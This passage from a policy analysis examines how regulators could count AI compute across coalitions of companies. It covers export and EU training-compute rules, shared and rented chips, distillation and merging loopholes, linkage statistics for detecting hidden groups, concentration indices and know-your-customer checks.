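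The rule is harder to apply to allied states. Two governments that agreed to train a military model on 50,000 chips each would meet the definition, even if an older treaty committed them only to "cooperate on AI" and didn't mention chips. But neither government's regulator could readily compel the other government to report, and both governments could withhold the evidence as secret. They would have to accept the limit in a separate treaty that also set out who could inspect their data centres. A country that supplies the chips can avoid this problem by treating several destinations as one, whether or not they have agreed to anything.

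### What current AI rules add up

No current US chip rule clearly treats independent buyers as one party when they agree to pool their chips. The main rules combine buyers based on other connections.

| Rule | What it adds up | What connects it |
|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Computing power provided to or for a company from a restricted country | Headquarters, ultimate parent, or whom the work is for |
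| US chip rule, January 2026 | Shipments of a chip to China and Macau | Destination |
| US Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Stakes held by listed parties | Ownership |
| California's SB 53, revenue threshold | Revenue of a developer and its affiliates | Common control |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Compute used to train a model | The model itself |

Only limits that apply to each party need an agreement test. The EU threshold applies to the model, so it doesn't need one. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes SB 53's duties for large developers, which include protocols for catastrophic risk and public reports on their models. The law's revenue threshold applies to each party, but under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a contract to train a model together does not necessarily make two developers affiliates.

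The November 2026 rule comes closest to an agreement test, by linking customers to the companies they work for and data centres to one another. National Law Review explains that it covers access that a restricted company gets through an intermediary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it covers customers who train models for such a company, so a Singaporean start-up that rented chips to build a model for a Chinese client would fall under it. The rule also treats data centres as a single unit if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data.

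They may also indirectly cover some partnerships between restricted companies. Suppose two Chinese companies each rent 8 million aggregate TPP abroad, below the rule's threshold of 12 million, and train one model for both of them. It is unclear whether the rule adds together the access of separate customers. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also requires a licence when remote access is used to train models for companies from restricted countries. One could argue that each partner is training the model for the other, so all 16 million count as access for either of them. A supplier who knew of the partnership would be unwise to assume otherwise, since "knowledge" under the export rules includes awareness of a high probability.

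One condition of the January 2026 rule limits total shipments, so it applies whether or not buyers have agreed to act together. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If American customers received 400,000, up to 200,000 could go to China and Macau, and buyers could not raise that total by pooling their orders. But one buyer could still take most of the 200,000, so the condition can't replace a cap on each customer.

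## Counting resources that are shared or cannot be transferred

After an agreement test has identified whose holdings to combine, a regulator still has to decide what to count. It could count the chips that members have installed, the capacity they have contracted for, the computing time they have used, or the FLOP they have used on one model. These measures can rank the same companies in different orders. None of them covers resources such as a licence in one company's name.

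### Four measures, four leaders

In this example, a cloud company owns 100,000 H100 chips. It rents 60,000 to a chatbot company and 30,000 to a research lab, and keeps 10,000 for its own work. A start-up has no chips yet, but a supplier has agreed to deliver 120,000 next year. The table measures use in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour).

| Company | Chips installed | Chips due under contract next year | Chip-hours used last month | FLOP spent on its largest model |
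|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 100,000 | 50,000 | 7.2 million | 2 × 10^25 |
| Chatbot company | 0 | 20,000 | 43.2 million | 5 × 10^25 |
| Research lab | 0 | 0 | 21.6 million | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Start-up | 0 | 120,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each company leads in one column. Installed chips show who can decide which customers get computing power when the current rentals end. Contracts show who may have a lot of computing power next year, although suppliers deliver late and buyers cancel. Chip-hours measure how much each company uses chips, but they combine training with everyday service, and the chatbot company may spend nearly all of its hours answering users' questions. The lab has the most heavily trained model because it used its 30,000 chips on a single job for six months.

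The right measure depends on the purpose of the limit. A safety regulator would look at the lab first. A competition authority might worry more about the start-up, since the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* suggests that authorities in this fast-moving market may need to calculate market shares from forward orders instead of the latest year's sales.

Heim and colleagues describe two ways for a compute provider to estimate how much compute a customer has used. The provider can multiply the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed rate of use, or it can use hardware measurements such as power draw and traffic between machines. Both methods give only an upper limit on the size of any single job, because the customer may have run several. The provider should record speed as well as total FLOP, since a customer who trains one model in stages at different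 providers may stay below a limit on the total at each.

### What the chip datasets count

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. To compare different chips, it converts them into H100 equivalents based on their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ownership estimates count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, not to the developer who rents them.

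The two datasets produce very different rankings for the end of 2025. Google owned around 5 million H100 equivalents and Meta 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. But OpenAI was probably the largest user among AI developers, with a median estimate of 1.74 million in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It was followed by Google's lab DeepMind with 1.58 million, Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab with 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, with about 600,000. The order at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's plausible range is 1 million to 2.5 million.

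Adding a figure from one dataset to a figure from the other can count the same chips twice. For example, Google's 5 million include chips that it rents to Anthropic, which are also included in Anthropic's 1.19 million.

Ownership figures are also imprecise. Epoch AI attributes ownership informally and may list a technology company as the owner of a data centre that outside investors partly own. It also counts a chip as sold once the manufacturer has delivered it to the immediate customer, which may only assemble servers. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

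AI developers rarely disclose what chips they use, so estimates of their use rely on indirect evidence, which can conflict. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data centre capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips, and warns that the memo may be biased because it is a competitor's estimate.

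These datasets help estimate the size of the largest players, but they can't show which players are working together. The ownership dataset puts all official purchases by mainland Chinese companies into a single category, which doesn't mean that the companies share their chips or that the government owns the chips. The dataset also leaves out computing power that these companies rent abroad. An investigator could learn roughly how many chips Chinese companies own in total, but not whether three of them are training a model together.

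### One cluster with four holders

Several organisations may legitimately claim the same chips. An investment fund might own 10,000 chips that a data centre company operates and a developer rents. The developer might use them to train a model for a drug company. If a regulator asks all four how many chips they have, each can truthfully answer 10,000. Adding the answers gives 40,000 chips when there are only 10,000.

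One solution is to count by a single role. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator and does not count them again for the tenants. Another is to keep a separate total for each role. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections from 2025, divides the world's compute once by owner and once by end user. Both methods give a sensible world total, but a coalition may contain the owner of one cluster and the tenant of another, so a regulator can't always count by a single role.

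To measure a group's compute, the regulator needs to list the clusters and count each chip once, even if several members have a claim to it. If a cloud company has 50,000 chips and a developer has access to 30,000, of which it rents 20,000 from that cloud company, the two have 60,000 between them. A regulator who knows only the two totals can conclude only that the combined figure is between 50,000 and 80,000, so it can't tell whether the group exceeds a cap of 75,000. The rental contracts show how much the holdings overlap, and members of a group near the cap would have a reason to exaggerate that overlap.

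Attributing the same chips to several parties can still be right when testing each party separately. The drug company and the developer might each need permission to train a model on 10,000 chips. The error comes only from adding their holdings together.

The regulator must also decide which kinds of claim on compute matter. Owners are the easiest to identify, and they have power because most leading developers depend on them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about two thirds of the world's AI compute. But a fund that leases out its chips for five years may have no say in what runs on them. The tenant usually does, unless it has sublet them. A drug company that uses a model running on those chips may know nothing about the hardware but still decide what the model is used for.

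A test based on a common purpose should probably count a chip if any member can decide what runs on it. The fund would then add nothing to a coalition's total during the lease. But if the fund could cancel the lease at a month's notice, it could use that threat to influence the developer's work, so the regulator would have reason to count its chips.

### Sharing a cluster by the hour

Two companies might share a cluster of 10,000 chips, with each getting the whole cluster for 12 hours a day. No chip works for both at once, but there are several ways to divide the cluster between them.

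| Attribution rule | Company A | Company B | Sum for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most chips available at any moment | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Average over the day | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Everything to a user with more than half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything to the operator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the most chips each company has at any moment correctly shows how large a job it can run during its shift, but these counts add up to 20,000 chips, more than the companies ever have between them. Counting the daily average gives the right total but makes company A look the same as a company with 5,000 chips of its own. The company with 5,000 chips could do as much work in a day but could not run a job that needed 10,000 chips at once.

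Crediting a shared cluster entirely to its main user doesn't work when two companies use it equally, and when they split it 51–49, one company is credited with the whole cluster. Crediting the cluster to its operator is simple, but it overstates the computing power of cloud companies and shows their customers as having none. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by counting recorded chip-hours, but the records exist only after the work is done. Chips that a company has reserved but left idle would not be counted, even though it could start using them tomorrow.

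The choice matters if A and B are secretly training one model. A trains it for 12 hours and saves the result, and B continues from there. After 50 days at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, training has used about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is over the EU's threshold of 10^25, but each company has contributed only 8.5 × 10^24, which is under it.

A regulator should therefore record each company's chip-hours and the number of chips it is using at each moment. It can add chip-hours across members without double counting if it attributes each hour to one user. To find the group's greatest speed, it should add the chips that members are using at the same moment and take the highest such total, which is 10,000 in this case. Adding each member's own maximum would give 20,000, which might wrongly put the group over a limit.

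### How the EU counts training compute

The EU's threshold avoids some of these difficulties because it applies to the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should calculate a model's training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

One way to calculate the compute used to train a model is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. A model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at half their peak speed used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

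For some large language models, a developer can estimate training compute without hardware records by multiplying the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. The Commission's example has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This method could be especially useful for a joint model, because a regulator who knew the model's size and the amount of training data could estimate the total compute without finding every cluster that contributed.

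Both methods count all operations equally, whatever the length of the numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer that switched to 8-bit training could therefore record up to twice as many FLOP on the same chips in the same time. TPP would barely change, since it multiplies speed by the length of the numbers.

As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions.

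| Counts towards the total | Does not need to count |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Training a parent model for distillation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
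| | Safety evaluations and other purely diagnostic work |
| | Experiments that help only through what people learn from them |

Synthetic data is computer-generated training material. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

Adding up the compute used to train each model in a merge closes a loophole. Three partners could each train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and then combine the weights. The combined model would count as at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

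Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, gives a coalition more room to stay below the threshold. One partner might use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a powerful parent model. Another could train a smaller model on the parent's answers, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including the compute needed to generate private answers. The smaller model would stay below the threshold even if it had acquired many of the parent's capabilities. There is a case for leaving out the parent's compute, since it already counts toward the parent's own total and counting it again for every descendant would inflate the figures. But FLOP alone would not show how much the second partner had gained.

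The exception for human learning has a similar effect. A partner could run expensive experiments, discover a better training method and explain it to the others, and the experiments would not count towards the others' models. A regulator would probably struggle to include them fairly, because useful lessons also spread through conferences and published papers.

The rules on modifying someone else's model create another gap. The European Commission generally treats a company as responsible for its modified version of a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If four partners modified the model one after another, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, every partner would stay below the threshold even though together they would use more compute than the original developer did.

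The arrangement may still be regulated, because the one-third mark is only indicative and work that partners do on behalf of the original developer counts as part of the original model. When a consortium commissions a model, the Commission says the coordinator is usually responsible, though the consortium itself may sometimes be. This determines who has to report, but only if the regulator knows the consortium exists.

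### Chips and copies of a model

A chip running one company's job can't run another's at full speed at the same time, but a company can copy model weights to a partner and keep its own copy. If two partners have 10,000 chips each, their combined total is 20,000, but two copies of the same model still count as one distinct model.

A regulator should count distinct models separately from the parties who hold them. The number of distinct models helps indicate what the group can do. Counting holders is also useful because each of them could continue alone if the coalition broke up. Five partners with the same weights are no more capable than one partner with the weights and all the group's chips, but taking the model away from them would require finding all five copies.

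Running a copy of a model still takes chips. If each running copy needs eight chips, a group with 10,000 chips can run 1,250 copies at once. Sending the weights to a member with no chips would not raise that number.

Copying can also produce a misleading total of training compute. Ten developers might each start from the weights of a public model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and use another 10^24 FLOP to train a new model from it. Under the EU's method, each new model would have a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Those figures are correct for the individual models, but adding them counts the original training run ten times and gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, when all the training took only 1.8 × 10^25.

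### Access that only one party may use

Some resources can't be transferred. An export licence may name one buyer, and a cloud contract may forbid the customer to resell its capacity. Permission to use a restricted model, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or the full cyber functions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, normally can't be transferred either. An aggregation rule that counted only resources members could transfer to each other would leave out all of these.

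The holder of a resource that cannot be transferred may still be able to use it for others. For example, a security firm with permission to use a restricted model could test its own software and that of four partners without giving any of them a password. A regulator would count one user if it counted only firms with permission, but five if it counted every firm that benefits.

Entitlement is much easier to check, because the supplier knows whom it has approved, but it misses everyone an approved customer acts for. Counting by benefit would include the partners. It could also include all 200 clients of an ordinary consultant and everyone who installs a security update that the model helped to write, many of whom would not know which model was used.

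Epoch AI had to decide how to count the compute that cloud companies used to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. It counted the compute for Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic paid for it and recorded all the revenue. It excluded the compute Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models from OpenAI's total, because OpenAI had not paid for the chips and had received only 20 percent of the revenue. The choice could change the estimates by around 10 to 25 percent.

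Revenue is an unreliable guide to who benefits, because a new contract can change it suddenly. OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's revenue from this service after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. A regulator counting by revenue would have removed some of Microsoft's chips from OpenAI's total, even though those chips continued to run the same models.

A compromise would be to count parties who can direct the work. The security firm's partners would count if they could choose the restricted model's tasks or had a reserved share of its time, but not if they only bought a finished report. The European Commission takes a related approach when customers adjust a model through a developer's online service, considering who controls the weights to decide who has modified the model. Directing the work seems the better test for finding members of a coalition, while entitlement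 remains the practical basis for granting or withdrawing access.

A usage limit can make permission to use a model partly like a supply of chips. If the supplier allows the firm 1,000 hours of model time a month, the firm can't use any hour it spends on a partner's problem for its own. But it can copy the answers freely. One hour might reveal a flaw in widely used software, which all five companies could then exploit or repair.

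Staff knowledge is even harder to count. An engineer can work on only one problem at a time, but can teach colleagues a method without forgetting it. A regulator could not tell from headcount or salaries which engineers know how to fix a failing training run.

Competition authorities have sometimes treated staff moves as more than ordinary hiring. According to the OECD, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft's hiring of key personnel from the AI company Inflection, together with a licence for its intellectual property, amounted to a merger, but one unlikely to reduce competition substantially. A count of Inflection's chips would have missed the main thing Microsoft acquired.

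### Resources that work only together

Adding up holdings works best when one member's resources can replace another's. It can mislead when each member supplies something the others lack. In this example, a running copy of a restricted model again needs eight chips:

- Company A has 20,000 chips and no model.
- Company B has the model and no chips.
- Company C has 20,000 chips and no model.

Neither A nor B can run the model alone, but together they can run 2,500 copies, even though B adds no chips to A's 20,000. A and C have 40,000 chips between them but can't run the model. A regulator that counted only chips would therefore treat A and C as the more powerful pair.

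The resource in shortest supply limits how many copies the group can run. If A's data centre has enough electricity for 12,000 chips, A and B can run only 1,500 copies, and adding C's chips there would not increase that number. A member with spare electricity might add more to the group than one with another 20,000 chips. Political scientists developed indices of joint power for a similar problem in voting, where a small party can decide the outcome if larger ones need its support.

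How much the companies gain from cooperating depends on what they could get elsewhere. If A could download a published model almost as good as B's, and B could rent chips from a cloud company within a week, stopping them from working together would achieve little. Their cooperation matters much more if only B has a model that good and every large cluster is fully booked. A regulator would have to check these alternatives before deciding how much weight to give the combination.

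Companies with complementary resources have a reason to cooperate, but most trade in computing power also combines complementary resources. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second one. The deal gave a developer with fast-growing demand access to a competitor's chips, but on its own it was an ordinary purchase of computing time.

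Competition authorities already assess such combinations without relying on a sum. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, which made networking equipment for data centres, their products did not overlap, so there were no market shares to add. Authorities instead examined whether Nvidia could use its position in one product to strengthen its position in the other, according to the OECD. The European Commission approved the deal without conditions in 2019, finding that any such strategy would affect only a small part of the market for Nvidia's chips. China's authority approved it in 2020 but required Nvidia to keep its products compatible with those of its rivals.

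## Whether adding up holdings can reveal a coalition

A regulator with good figures for every company's compute might hope that adding them up would expose hidden groups, as well as settle how to treat known ones. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Regulators can see what each party holds.
2. They can see the ties between parties.
3. The holdings add up to a meaningful total.
4. When a group's total is above the limit, its members are probably coordinating.

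The premises about counting have the most support. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI compute as detectable and quantifiable, since a large cluster contains tens of thousands of chips and consumes up to dozens of megawatts. A regulator can also add up chips if it counts each one once, but a chip total gives little information about a group in which one member has the model and another has the hardware. The premise about ties is weaker, and the last premise is false even if all the others are true.

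### What a regulator can see

Holdings are easiest to see among the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list individually, including dozens of smaller cloud companies. A coalition of modest buyers would probably form among these owners.

Some holdings may not appear in any dataset. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders can mostly detect facilities of 10,000 or more H100 equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them, but cannot rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. A facility near the top of that range could hold a buyer's whole quota of 75,000 H200s.

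Even for well-known companies, errors grow when a regulator adds estimates together. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using between 842,000 and 1.72 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Meta's frontier lab between 606,000 and 1.64 million. The two are competitors, but if a regulator had to test their combined use against a limit of 2.2 million, the summed estimates would range from about 1.4 million to almost 3.4 million. The true total is unlikely to be at either extreme, and billing records would narrow the range, but public estimates could not show whether the total exceeded the limit.

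The OECD notes that companies in the AI compute supply chain increasingly own stakes in one another, so a shared investor is becoming weaker evidence of a coalition. The most important ties are the ones that members hide, and each compute provider sees only its own customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that providers share information to identify buyers who spread their purchases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap when AI agents from different organisations interact without a platform between them, because nobody is naturally placed to notice that some of them are accumulating capability.

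### Why totals cannot pick out a group

Suppose 20 firms each hold 5 percent of a country's AI chips, and no party may hold more than 20 percent. Any five firms together hold 25 percent, which is over the limit, and there are 15,504 ways to choose five firms from 20. If each firm could belong to only one coalition, at most four of those groups could actually be coalitions. Groups of six or more firms would also be over the limit, which brings the number of possible coalitions to more than a million.

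Better data on holdings would not reveal a coalition, because an agreement between firms does not by itself change the total they hold. Five rivals with a combined 25 percent still have 25 percent the day after they agree to work together. A regulator can learn something if the holdings change in a coordinated way, for instance if all five firms place matching orders in one week, but that evidence comes from the timing of the orders.

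If holdings are unequal, a regulator could rule out any group whose combined holdings fall below the limit, but it would still need some other reason to suspect one of the remaining groups more than another. *De Facto Control* (2017), which applies game theory to company ownership, lists seven possible coalitions among three stockholders, counting each person alone as one, and raises the same question of how to know which will form.

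### Adding evidence of ties

An investigator could draw the parties as points in a network and link any two that evidence connects. They might have a common owner, pay each other, share staff or contracts, or order chips around the same time. Each kind of evidence has innocent explanations. Engineers change jobs, investors back several start-ups in one field, and many buyers order when a new chip goes on sale.

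Coalitions are also rare among all the pairs that an investigator would have to check. A compute provider with 1,000 customers has 499,500 pairs of customers. Suppose 50 pairs are truly working together, as they would be if there were five coalitions of five members who all dealt with one another. If a test catches 90 percent of true pairs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will produce these results:

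| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly tied | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not tied | about 4,995 | about 494,455 | 499,450 |
| All pairs | about 5,040 | about 494,460 | 499,500 |

Only about one flag in 112 is correct, and an investigator who spent an hour on each would need more than two years to check them all. The test is fairly accurate by ordinary standards, but a 1 percent error rate across about half a million unconnected pairs produces about 5,000 false flags. To produce no more false flags than true ones, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one unconnected pair in 11,000.

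A second, equally accurate test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first test's, leaving about 40 true pairs and 50 false ones. In practice, the errors are often correlated. Two small companies that use the same accountant may also share a postal address, a payment service and a filing date for that reason, so testing for all four would provide little more evidence than testing for one.

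### From pairs to groups

The limit applies to a group's total, so linked pairs must be combined into groups. The simplest method is chaining, which puts A, B and C in one group if A is linked to B and B to C. In the example, 5,040 links among 1,000 customers give each customer an average of about ten. If the false links fell at random, chaining would put almost every customer in a single group. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.2 percent would still leave roughly 800 customers in that group.

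Attempts to group Bitcoin addresses by owner have wrongly merged separate owners. A user can create any number of addresses, so analysts try to work out which belong to the same person. When someone spends part of a coin, the remainder returns to the payer as change, often at a new address. Identifying that address links it to the old one. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, trained a program to identify change with a false-positive rate of only 0.044 percent. When they chained the links together, 223.9 million addresses ended up in one group, which contained 113 of the 273 exchanges, gambling sites and other services they could identify by name.

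To prevent such mergers, Möser and Narayanan used evidence that two groups were separate. If the program identified a payment from one group to another with high confidence, it kept them apart, on the assumption that people don't normally pay themselves. The giant group disappeared, and only seven cases remained in which two known services had merged. The method blocked 413,608 mergers, probably including some correct ones. It also depended on a strict threshold, under which the program could identify the change in only about half of the transactions. When they allowed a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the number of wrongly merged cases rose to 60.

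The Bitcoin safeguard doesn't transfer directly to compute. A payment between two Bitcoin addresses suggests that they have different owners, but two companies may pay each other as part of a joint project. An investigator would need other evidence that the companies are independent, such as their bidding against each other for the same chips.

Incomplete records make chaining worse. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant entry that contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". Nothing in the entry contradicts the records of a branch in Portland or another in Seattle, so it matches both, and chaining then merges the two branches. A shell company with little on file could link unrelated customers in the same way.

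Pavani and colleagues compared chaining with two stricter methods. One lets each record join only its best match. The other compares up to three typical records from each of two groups, and a single mismatch prevents a merger. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a method finds more true matches and fewer false ones.

| Records | Best match only | Chaining | Merging after comparison |
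|---|---|---|---|
| 1,879 bibliographic entries | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| 3,054 settlements | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| 193,750 music entries | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| 5 million general records | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining worked well on the bibliographic entries, where the initial matches were very accurate. The strictest method split up entries that belonged together. On the two largest datasets, chaining failed completely. Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining is safe when more than 90 percent of the initial matches are correct and produces giant groups when fewer than half are correct. In the 1,000-customer example, fewer than 1 percent of the initial matches would be correct.

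Stricter grouping can make it easier for a coalition to hide. One method in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) admits a record to a group only if it links directly to the record at the centre, which produces more groups than chaining does. The method would split a coalition that passed everything along a line of intermediaries into several groups, and each group's holdings might fall below the limit.

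An investigator could go further and require a link between every pair of members. If errors were independent, this would remove nearly all false groups of four or more from the example, though about 166 false trios would remain. But a true coalition of five has ten pairs, and a test that catches 90 percent of true links would have only a 35 percent chance of finding all ten. The requirement would also not help with the accountant, whose 20 clients might all appear linked to one another.

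### Using totals to decide where to look

Totals are much more useful for deciding which possible groups would matter. Suppose only the 50 largest of the 1,000 customers hold enough chips for any two of them to exceed the limit. They form just 1,225 pairs. If five of those pairs are working together, the same test would find four or five of them and wrongly flag about 12 others. An investigator could check all of these in a few days. But the search would miss 25 small customers who were pooling their chips.

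Economists and voting theorists have developed measures that can refine such a ranking. In the following example, five companies hold all the AI chips in a region, and a project needs more than half of those chips.

| Company | Share of chips | Share squared | Groups that need it | Banzhaf share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 1,225 | 10 | 38% |
| B | 25% | 625 | 6 | 23% |
| C | 20% | 400 | 6 | 23% |
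| D | 12% | 144 | 2 | 8% |
| E | 8% | 64 | 2 | 8% |
| Total | 100% | 2,458 | 26 | 100% |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squared percentage shares. Here it is 2,458, out of a maximum of 10,000 if one company held everything. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which US competition authorities use for mergers, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 points is significant. The Global Legal Post reports that the authorities decided to keep the 2023 guidelines under the second Trump administration. Combining two companies raises the index by twice the product of their shares, so counting B and C as one adds 2 × 25 × 20, or 1,000 points, and brings the total to 3,458.

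That increase would be a reason to examine a possible coalition between B and C, but someone has to decide to group them before calculating it. The choice of grouping can greatly change the result. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the index for AI models near 500 when it counts each firm separately and above 5,000 when it groups them by country. The higher figure does not show that all the developers in a country are conspiring.

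The index also depends on what is measured. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses business ties among 740 companies in chips, hardware and compute to calculate an index equivalent to 540 points. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a single firm has 86 percent of the market for AI accelerators, which would alone contribute almost 7,400 points to an index based on market share in accelerators.

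Another measure is the smallest group that reaches a majority. Starting with the largest company, an investigator adds the next largest until the total passes 50 percent. Here A and B are enough, with 60 percent, and so are A and C. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for company ownership, by which under 2 percent of shareholders could control more than 80 percent of the world's listed capital. A small number means that few people would have to agree and keep a secret, but it is not evidence that they have agreed.

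The Banzhaf index measures how often a party is decisive. To calculate it, voting theorists list every possible group of parties and count the groups that have a majority but would lose it if the party left. They call each group a coalition, even if its members have never spoken. A is decisive ten times, B and C six times each, and D and E twice each. Dividing each count by the total of 26 gives the Banzhaf shares. B and C have the same share because B's extra 5 percent of the chips never changes an outcome.

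If B and C act as one, they hold 45 percent and need only one of the other companies to reach a majority. Their joint Banzhaf share rises slightly, from 46 to 50 percent. A's share falls from 38 to 17 percent, the same as that of the much smaller D and E, even though A still has all its chips. The Herfindahl index would not reveal this change in A's position.

An investigator who had heard rumours of agreements between several pairs could use these results to decide which to check first. A would have a majority with either B or C, so the investigator would start with those two rumours. B and C together would still need another partner. The rumour about D and E could wait, because they hold only 20 percent between them.

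The Banzhaf index can mislead about real coalitions, since it gives equal weight to every possible group, including groups of companies that would never cooperate. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) reports that such indices have not been widely accepted for studying shareholder votes, because of computational and conceptual problems and inconsistent results. Compute also has no natural equivalent of a majority vote. If a dangerous training run needed only 15 percent of the region's chips, A, B or C could carry it out alone, and measuring who could assemble a majority would miss that risk.

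### Getting members to come forward

A defender of aggregation rules could reply that regulators don't have to find coalitions themselves if members have good reason to report them. Under an agreement test, the three buyers with 70,000 chips each would know they had to declare their joint project. A penalty for silence and a reward for informers would give them and their employees a reason to report it. Cartel law already works partly this way. In the US and the EU, the first member to confess can escape prosecution or a fine.

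How well this works depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose staying hidden is worth $20 million to a group, and each person who knows has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. If 30 people know, the chance that at least one reports is about 45 percent, so a fine of more than $44 million would make hiding a money-loser on average. If only five people know, the chance falls below 10 percent and the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

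A joint training run would normally involve many engineers and finance staff who could report it to the regulator, but most of them might see only their own company's part and never realise that there was a coalition. Rewards would also attract mistaken and malicious reports about ordinary research partnerships. Even so, a report with a signed contract attached is a far better lead than one of 5,040 automated flags.

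Penalties and rewards work less well across borders. An American regulator can't easily fine a company with no American assets, and an employee abroad may risk prosecution for handing over company records. Refusing future chip deliveries would be a more practical penalty, though it would have little effect on a group that already had enough chips.

This reply is a persuasive argument for the rule, since without a duty to declare, an informer would have nothing to report. The duty also simplifies an investigator's job, because an undeclared agreement is a breach whether or not the project is harmful. But investigators would still find the group through people and documents, and would use its combined holdings only to determine whether it had to declare itself.

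Parties may also restructure to avoid a rule once they know its terms. Tech Policy Press questions whether a legal test with a precise boundary can restrain companies that design their deals to stay outside it. Its concern is that a few firms can both hold stakes in most frontier AI developers and supply them, without any one relationship amounting to control.

The same could happen to the tests for ties. If coalitions learned that investigators looked for shared directors and direct payments, they would avoid both, while innocent companies would carry on as before. If the catch rate in the earlier example fell from 90 to 30 percent, the test would find 15 true pairs and still raise 4,995 false alarms. Regulators could keep some of their methods secret, but the definition of a group has to be public because companies need to know what the law requires.

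Some rearrangements serve the rule's purpose. If five firms with 5 percent each expelled one member to meet the 20 percent limit, the group would lose a fifth of its chips. But the group would give up almost nothing by relabelling its partnership as a supplier with four customers. Regulators can make this evasion harder by looking at who chooses the training jobs and who can use the finished model, whatever the contracts call the parties. To escape such a test, the members would have to give up joint control of the model, which may have been their reason for cooperating.

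## Know-your-customer checks by chip sellers and data centres

Before anyone can apply a legal test to a group, someone has to find out who owns its members and what they are doing together. Suppliers are well placed to ask because they can withhold the chips until they get an answer. In November 2026, the US government gave this task to companies that sell advanced AI chips and to the foreign data centres that install them.

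### From bank accounts to rented chips

Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where they are stricter for riskier customers. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, covers simplified, standard and enhanced checks in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026).

American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers deposit $9,000 at a time. Splitting an activity so that each part stays below a reporting limit is called structuring, and in American banking it is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source. A developer could do much the same with compute by renting a few hundred chips from each of several suppliers.

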